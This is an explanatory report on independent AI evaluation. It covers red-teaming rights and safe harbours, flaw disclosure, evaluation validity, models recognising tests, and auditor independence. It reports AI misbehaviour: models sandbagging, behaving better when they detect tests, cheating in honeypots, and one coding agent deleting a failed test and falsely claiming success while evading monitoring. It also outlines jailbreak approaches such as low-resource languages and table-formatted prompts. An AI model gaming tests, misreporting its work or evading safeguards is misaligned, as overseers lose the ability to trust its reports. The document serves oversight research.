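Most of what outside researchers find shows up in a model's outputs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from earlier research. Some researchers got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and others used developers' own fine-tuning services to remove a model's safety training. The writer Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen, who co-authored the 2024 paper, reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem".

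Ordinary users also notice harms that a developer's checks miss. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children. According to Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, users rather than xAI's internal processes seem to have reported this.

Outsiders have more trouble explaining what they find. They cannot switch off the filters to learn why a chatbot refused a request, and the developer may change the model before anyone can repeat the test.

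### Terms of service, bans and computer-misuse law

To find out whether safeguards work, a tester has to try to break them, which developers' terms of service generally forbid. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and concluded that the terms would prohibit research into breaking safeguards. Some clauses also affect researchers who aren't trying to break anything. Anthropic barred users from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out ordinary studies of public feeling. OpenAI required its approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it.

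Developers usually penalize uninvited testing by banning the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without explanation or refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars. Researchers also told Longpre and colleagues that fear of a ban led people to pick milder subjects, such as text instead of images. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such work, so it doesn't show how common bans are or how many people never started.

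An account ban is hard to judge without a full explanation. Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI emailed a security researcher to say it was closing their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had written about taking control of a Samsung television, but denied using OpenAI's products to look for flaws. By 28 October, OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban.

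Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works. It is uncertain how either law applies to someone who only types a manipulative prompt. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

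The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. The policy does not stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), also says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

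### A legal and a technical safe harbour

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The developer would also treat their work as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and make it known that they had acted in good faith if somebody else sued them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and offer a transparent appeal if it did penalise them.

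Both promises would cover research into any output the usage policy forbids, unless the research itself broke the law. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court could decide afterwards whether someone had kept to these rules, so the company would not make the final decision about who had acted in good faith.

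The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may enter the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted bodies could approve researchers, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Researchers could instead register their names, accounts, topics and dates in advance. If a filter flagged an account, the developer would compare its activity with the registered plan before deciding whether to suspend it.

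Registration would work well for a university laboratory but less well for hobbyists and freelance journalists, because one suggested test is whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution. Southen, an independent artist, might have failed that test. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of service, but it calls for ethical oversight, which few hobbyists can arrange. An appeals panel should therefore also accept a clear written plan from someone without an institution.

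Neither promise protects researchers from prosecution. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the reason, and only governments can make exceptions.

The proposal came with a survey of seven companies' policies at the time. Anthropic and Meta protected security research only, and each reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed attacks on its API for testing but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI added some protection for research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month calling for a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

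### Who protects testers now

Protection has grown since then but remains partial. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection.

In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI promised a safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed its policy, and said it might reward academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases". In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of problems such as agents that attackers can hijack (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them. Its biology programme admits selected applicants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

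Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers rewards for universal jailbreaks of the company's best-protected models. Anthropic also accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email. In May 2026, HackerOne's record of Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme listed a safe harbour for security research but not for AI research. Anthropic (2026) was closing that programme and moving reports to its bug bounty, so the record does not establish what protection testers have today.

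HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. But the promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). Someone who tests a hospital's chatbot may therefore need permission from both the hospital and the model's developer.

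Smaller companies often have no policy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 companies selling AI products had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and about two-thirds of those policies included a safe harbour.

The legal half of the 2024 proposal has therefore advanced further than the technical half. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate without waiting for a law. Until they do, a tester should save a dated copy of the current rules and ask for written permission where the rules are unclear.

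### One flaw from report to publication

A tester who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, calls for a dependable way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit that paper with the idea of accepting every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves an attacker. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and built a form that can send one report to many organisations.

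Suppose a pharmacist tests a public chatbot at home. It refuses to state dangerous doses of a heart medicine, but answers in 12 of 40 attempts when she formats the request like a table from a pharmacy's stock system. The same format works on models from two other developers, and one of those models has public weights.

On the FLARE-AI form, she first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm (no), whether someone could use it with bad intent (yes), and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (no). A yes to the last question would bring up guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence can be illegal. Only six fields are required, but she fills in more. She gives the model and version, her country, the prompts and the success rate, and says that she used the website instead of the API. She adds that she has not published anything. Recipients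 say this information helps them decide what is urgent, though only two of the surveyed systems included a question about it.

Someone at the developer must now triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging its severity and passing it to the right team. If the trick works 30 per cent of the time, a person who tries it once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a refusal and may close the report. With ten independent attempts, the chance of seeing only refusals falls to about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰), so the trick's success rate is one of the most useful things in the report.

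The other two developers need to know, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI suggests recipients and sends the report to those she selects. She should send the working prompts to the three developers and to the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the response to software flaws that affect several companies. A summary is enough for public databases. The developers should also warn business customers, since a hospital can stop its chatbot from answering questions about doses long before anyone retrains the model.

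If she reports the flaw on 2 March and allows 90 days, the deadline is 31 May. All three developers should have the same deadline, because the first to announce a fix could reveal the trick to people attacking the other models. The coordinator might agree to a short extension if a fix is nearly ready, or publish a warning early if attackers are already using the trick.

On 31 May she tests again. The first developer's model refuses all 40 times. The trick could still work up to about 7 per cent of the time, by the formula used earlier for red-team results. The second developer has added a filter to its website but not to its API. The third has released a corrected model, but anyone who downloaded the old one can keep using it. She publishes the type of weakness, the versions, the dates and the success rates, but leaves out the exact table because it still works on the old copies.

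FLARE-AI is promising but unproven. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Where software security is a poor guide

This procedure comes from software security, where a company usually reproduces a reported bug, writes a patch and sends it to customers before the reporter publishes. Bug bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the company would spend to find the same flaws itself.

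AI companies readily accept reports of flaws that look like software bugs. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, unauthorised access to data was eligible in all nine mentions and prompt injection in 10 of 14, but jailbreaks were eligible in only 3 of 11 and false statements by a model in 1 of 7. Yet most of the public AI incidents in the study concerned harmful content and other safety problems, which these policies tend to exclude.

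The companies give several reasons. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be impossible. Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and OpenAI mentions problems it cannot fix directly. Google's first reason is weak when the user wants help to hurt someone else. Faults in a model are harder to patch than faults in ordinary software, because retraining may reduce a fault without removing it and may cause new ones. But the developer can still add a filter, restrict a product or warn customers, so the lack of a patch doesn't justify ignoring a report.

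It is harder to decide how reliably an attack must work before a developer accepts a report of it. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, though an attacker who kept sending letters to a hospital's AI agent would probably succeed before long. The rule spares staff from investigating flukes and would be reasonable as a condition for payment. Developers should still accept reports of rarer failures when the harm is serious.

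It is also harder to work out who is affected by a model flaw than by a software bug. A software bug usually affects products that share some code, so a coordinator can work out whom to tell. The pharmacist's trick worked on models from three developers that may share no code, and the only way to find out which other models are vulnerable is to test them. More people then have to know about the trick, which makes a leak before the deadline more likely.

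### Open weights, free credits and the Digital Services Act

A tester who downloads a model with public weights has no account for the developer to suspend. The developer cannot change or withdraw the downloaded copy, so other people can repeat the experiment exactly. The tester can also read activations or fine-tune the model without the developer's permission. Longpre and colleagues said in 2024 that most independent red teaming they knew of focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models, partly because Llama users could not lose access in the middle of a study.

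Downloading a model leaves testers with some legal risk. The Llama 2 licence ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Testers may also learn little about the products most people use, which run on other models and have filters and hidden instructions. A tester who develops an attack on an open model still needs an account to try it on a closed one.

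Researcher credit programmes give approved researchers free or cheaper use of an API, which matters to a student who needs thousands of answers. But credits do not protect an account from suspension unless the developer says so. The developer usually chooses who gets them, and Longpre and colleagues found that programmes often did not tell applicants they had been rejected. A public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which already distributes some developers' credits, could choose more fairly.

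The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and apply through a national regulator, which excludes most hobbyists and many journalists. The Act gives them access to data, but not permission to attack a model. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was still unclear whether the Act covered language models.

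### Abusers and poor reports

Developers may fear that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules and can show afterwards that they did. This is a good answer for the legal promise, because a court can examine the evidence before deciding whether the promise applies. It is less convincing for the technical promise, because if a developer leaves a suspicious account open, an impostor may get dangerous information before anyone reviews the case.

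The developer could pause such an account, contact the researcher and promise a decision within a few days. Developers can reasonably admit only vetted testers for work on biological weapons, though a non-disclosure agreement should not let them keep a serious finding secret forever. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poor English needs no such precautions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-offs need more evidence.

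A more ordinary danger is a flood of poor reports. Rewards attract people who hope to be paid for trivial findings, and AI makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. An easier reporting form could make this worse. If 100 people each send a worthless report to 12 organisations, staff across those organisations have 1,200 reports to reject.

If reports had to include the model version, the prompts and the number of successful attempts, many false ones would be quick to check. For flaws that affect several developers, one coordinator could test each report before passing it on, so that a false report is checked once rather than by every developer. The developers are the obvious ones to pay for these checks, since they benefit from the free testing.

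## Checking what the results support and reporting them

Anyone with the pharmacist's prompts can confirm that the flaw she reported exists. A good result is harder to check. A model can do well because the test measured something easier than its name suggests, because the evaluator did not try hard enough to find failures, or because the model detected that it was being tested. Customers may also get a different version from the one tested. A reviewer has to consider each possibility before accepting a conclusion such as "the model is safe for hospitals".

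### Does the test measure what it names?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability or quality the tester wants to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts asked what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what task it used to do so, how its makers scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the scores.

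GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of school maths word problems. Its makers described it as a way to probe informal reasoning. A model gets a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that reasons soundly can still miss the point by misreading the problem or making an arithmetic error, and the makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. Models can also answer correctly by remembering the questions from training. They did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original ones were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that claims about logical reasoning in general need more support.

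In a review of benchmark papers published at conferences up to 2024, only about half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review did not cover developers' unpublished safety tests, but a reviewer should not assume that those are better.

If a developer reports that its model answers 95 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, the score is weak evidence of how well a hospital chatbot that uses the model would advise patients. An exam question supplies every fact needed to answer it, while a patient may forget to mention a second medicine. The reviewer should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong. If the scoring program rejected "0.5 g" because it expected "500 mg", the score understates the model's accuracy.

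### Did the evaluator draw out the full ability?

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator may reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it try many times or train it further. A hundred failures to produce a working attack may reflect only poor elicitation, so they are weaker evidence than a single success, which proves that the model can produce one.

The wording of a question can greatly affect how capable a model appears. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could produce results little better than chance on another. An evaluator who used the same questions for every model would have wrongly concluded that some models lacked the ability.

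Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which the highest scores came from answers that the model rarely gave. The model could do the tasks but was unlikely to solve them on any one attempt. A test that allows only one attempt will mostly record failures on such tasks.

A model might also underperform deliberately. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a person could instruct a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A model could also do this without being told to, for example to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

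To judge a negative result, a reviewer can ask whether scores were still rising when the evaluator stopped. If each extra week of work had raised the success rate, the final figure is a minimum. The reviewer can also ask whether the same procedure finds the ability in a model known to have it, preferably one that researchers have trained to hide it. If the procedure fails on that model, its failure on the new model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. Even after a thorough search, the evaluator should write "we did not find this ability" and describe the search, because the search cannot show that the model lacks it.

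### Do customers get the tested version?

A reviewer should compare each part of the tested and released versions, including the model, filters, hidden instructions, tools and limit on step-by-step thinking. Developers cannot always supply the final set-up in time. For example, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's updated safeguards.

Some results still hold when the released system differs from the one tested. If an evaluator found no working attack with the filters off, adding filters before release should not create one. If the evaluator tested only with the filters on, the result no longer holds once the developer loosens them. Either result may fail if the developer adds tools.

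Developers can also mislead readers by publishing only the results with safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues point out that this makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. The most useful report gives results with safeguards on and off. When the final version of the system arrives late, the evaluator can at least rerun a sample of the tests on it and report any changes.

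### Did the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and four colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model which kind it was seeing, using a fixed set of five questions. Li and colleagues report that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work (0.5 is chance level).

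Li and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions by how well they worked on GPT-4.1, so the results may have underestimated other models' ability to recognise tests. The transcripts of real use also came from a mixture of models, which affected the answers because every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues chose separate questions for each model and collected 746 newer transcripts. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two models with public weights, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

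Researchers in both studies asked models directly whether they were being tested, so the results measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it notices one unprompted or behaves differently as a result. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes some evidence of changed behaviour from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed activity inside the model that was associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour had apparently depended on recognising the test, which is consistent with the earlier experiment in which researchers deleted thoughts about being tested from o3's reasoning.

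A later study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six heeded warnings less often in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

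The models' guesses about the purpose of the test help explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. To check whether the guesses caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them the right purpose raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The test matched real cases only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample, but the experiment makes the explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would.

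Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, seems more sensitive to such cues. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a honeypot, a test that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with Hsu and Arnesen's result. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

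The same post shows how a honeypot score could mislead readers. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring. It seemed to peralice that the two models lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is mainly better at avoiding obvious traps. If so, the honeypot scores partly measure how well a model recognises honeypots.

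Awareness of being tested can make a model look better or worse, so a reviewer cannot correct for it by a fixed amount. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the individual scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic computer systems. OpenAI warns that this work never ends, because newer models may recognize a scenario as artificial when earlier ones did not.

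*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method in which a new model writes the next reply in anonymised conversations that users had with an older one. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a trial with four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use.

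The method is less convincing for agents. A second model has to simulate the responses from the agent's tools, and any inconsistency can reveal that the agent is being tested. Most outside evaluators also have no access to a developer's user conversations. They could use public collections such as WildChat, but OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not reveal the same failures.

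Outsiders can also study real use after release. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 programming sessions for the nonprofit Transluce. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. These sessions were real use, so the models had few cues that they were being evaluated. But the sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, and agents may behave differently for other users. This kind of study also comes too late to stop a release.

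A developer could train a model to stop mentioning tests, but this might only hide its awareness of them. Hobbhahn sees no clear remedy that avoids this risk. For now, the most practical step is to publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results, as Li and colleagues recommend. If the model recognises nearly every scenario, readers should treat its good behaviour as evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

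### Short deadlines and late access

Evaluators who have only a few weeks mostly rely on existing tests. Any fault they find still counts, but finding none in so short a time is weak evidence that the model has none.

In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo warned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. To find out, Apollo would probably have needed new or more realistic tests, which are difficult to build in a few days.

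NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model because it ended up with only four business days to test it. Knowing that SecureBio tested Astra is therefore not enough to conclude that it covered everything it normally would.

When time is short, evaluators may have to take a developer's word for what they cannot check. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That statement is useful, but a report should keep it separate from METR's own evidence.

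A model that the evaluator receives just before release is likely to be close to the final version, but the developer then has little time to fix anything the evaluator finds. A better schedule gives the evaluator an early version for most of the work and reserves the last few days for checking the final one. If that is impossible, the report should list the tests the evaluator planned but had to drop.

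### What a report must contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances behind an evaluation, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts. An audit card covers six subjects, and for each one the auditor should justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limits.

Staufer and colleagues then checked 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. For each subject, they gave a report 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The table shows the average scores alongside invented entries for the hospitals' ten-day test.

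| Subject | The hospitals' entry | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors were | Two security specialists and a hospital IT manager, none of whom has worked for the developer | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | The release candidate of 20 April with customers' filters, instructions and tools; the result lapses after six months or any change to these | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 300 requests written beforehand; code counts as working if it breaks into a test copy of the software | 1.15 |
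| Access and resources | Ten business days; filters on and off; written reasoning and word probabilities; no fine-tuning and no helpful-only version | 0.35 |
| Integrity | The hospitals chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee; the developer could correct factual errors | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | An outside specialist checked the scoring; readers can send corrections to a named person | 1.10 |

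Only 3 of the 20 reports covered how the developer had chosen the evaluators, what conflicts of interest they had or what their contracts said, which readers need to know to judge independence. Those three mostly described people hired for comparison with the model. Seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources, and none stated what changes would make its results obsolete. The reports also scored poorly on assumptions, at 0.56. An example of an assumption is the hospital auditor's belief that the 300 requests resemble what real attackers would ask.

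These scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was. A report could earn full marks by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Practice has also changed since early 2025, as several evaluators now follow AEF-1, which covers disclosure of test conditions and conflicts of interest. One of these disclosures made SecureBio's short deadline public. Still, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR in September 2026 that transparency was quite poor overall.

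Staufer and colleagues accept that filling in a card takes time that a small team could spend on testing. But it need not take long, because the auditor knows most of the entries before testing begins.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the developer's website announces:

> Independent experts have confirmed that our model cannot help criminals attack hospitals.

The ten-day test does not support this. "Cannot" turns a failed search into proof of inability, and the model in fact produced nine working attacks with its filters off. "Our model" could mean any version, and "attack hospitals" covers fraud, blackmail and software that nobody tested. The auditor could defend this version:

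> Over ten business days from 20 April, we sent the release candidate 300 requests for code to break into one hospital software package. None produced a working attack with the filters on, but nine did with them off. We did not fine-tune the model or test a helpful-only version, so others may be able to get more from it. We do not know whether it recognised our requests as a test. This result expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, filters or tools.

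The new version is much longer and less suited to marketing, but a hospital can act on it, for example by asking the developer to announce any change to the filters. If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the second or third, with the version and date added and preferably with both results together.

### The charge of unearned credibility

Some critics say that audits do harm by giving companies a reputation for safety that the audit work doesn't justify. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies in many industries have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them, and that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the company publishes only the flattering parts. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. NPR found that developers' own safety reports often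 mention an outside evaluation but give few details of how the evaluator reached the results. Readers of such a report may be reassured more by the evaluator's name than by the evidence.

Evaluations need to continue, because without them the public would have only the developers' word. Stosz regards their results as some of the best evidence about the safety of these models. Evaluations can also provide evidence against a suspected fault. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, for example, thinks there is now strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

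Better reporting can remove some of the unearned credibility. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. They will miss a warning on page 40, so the report should state its main limitations in the same paragraph as its conclusion. The evaluator can also ask for a contract that requires the developer to quote this paragraph in full whenever it uses the evaluator's name. If the developer still overclaims, the evaluator should correct it in public, as METR's staff did when they insisted that their early testing of GPT-4 was not an audit.

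Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be unable to verify what an audit card discloses. Customers could also treat the card as another seal of approval without reading it. And full disclosure does not improve a poor test. If four days of testing were too few to support any conclusion about a danger, the evaluator should say so and should not let the developer list the danger as tested.

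## Securing the auditor's independence

An evaluator who stops a developer from overclaiming may lose the developer's next contract. Whether the evaluator can take that risk depends on who holds five powers over the audit. In the hospitals' ten-day test, the hospitals held some of these powers and the developer held others.

| Power | How a developer could abuse it | Who held it in the hospitals' test |
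|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Pick a lenient one | The hospitals |
| Paying | Reward kind reports with more work | The hospitals, through a fixed fee |
| Setting the scope | Keep the riskiest system or the frankest employee out of reach | The hospitals wrote the question, but the developer decided what the auditor could see |
| Editing or blocking the report | Remove embarrassing findings | The developer could correct factual errors only |
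| Ending the arrangement | Refuse access next time | The developer |

The developer could not reward the hospitals' auditor with money, but it could deny the auditor access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may feel pressure from the risk of losing access even if nobody threatens them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that changing these powers makes auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it about 24,000 rupees on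 average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 plants. They worked with the regulator and put a random half of the plants under new rules:

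- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These were called back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

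The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers back-checked a sample of those plants too, and found that many of their auditors' reports were false. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings.

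Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

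The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the drop at 28 per cent in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

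Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but seldom took either step against plants only slightly over.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee.

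### What carries over to AI

A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a factory that chooses and pays its auditor. Before the trial, Gujarat already certified auditors, required them to rotate and threatened to strike them off, but these popular remedies achieved little while plants could choose a lenient auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

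Back-checks would be harder to copy because two red teams may find different faults in the same model, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could at least rerun the first team's recorded tests if the developer had kept the version of the model they tested. Repeating one in five audits at the lowest assurance level would add about $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of each.

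AI auditors also do too few audits for a 20 per cent chance of a back-check to deter them. If each plant had that chance, a Gujarat team with 15 plants, the most the rules allowed, would have about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding every back-check (0.8¹⁵). An AI evaluator with two audits a year would have a 64 per cent chance (0.8²). An AI scheme should therefore check a much larger share of audits, perhaps all of those that support a major release.

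Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but only a handful of organisations test frontier models, and each has its own speciality, such as deception or biological weapons. Evaluators would therefore have to be drawn at random from those qualified in each subject. Each assignment could last several years, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

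The largest difference is legal. A Gujarat plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, although about 30 per cent of the plants in the trial submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can usually refuse to let them in.

### Who could employ the auditors

Mökander and colleagues listed five kinds of organisation that could audit language models. Each would be independent of some people and dependent on others.

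| Model | Main advantage | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm paid by the audited company | Can grow quickly and pay specialists well | Wants the client's next contract |
| Government agency | Can have legal powers and secret knowledge | Political pressure |
| Industry body | Developers share costs and information | Developers control it |
| Non-profit organisation funded by donations | Does not need developers' money | Needs their access, and its donors' goodwill |
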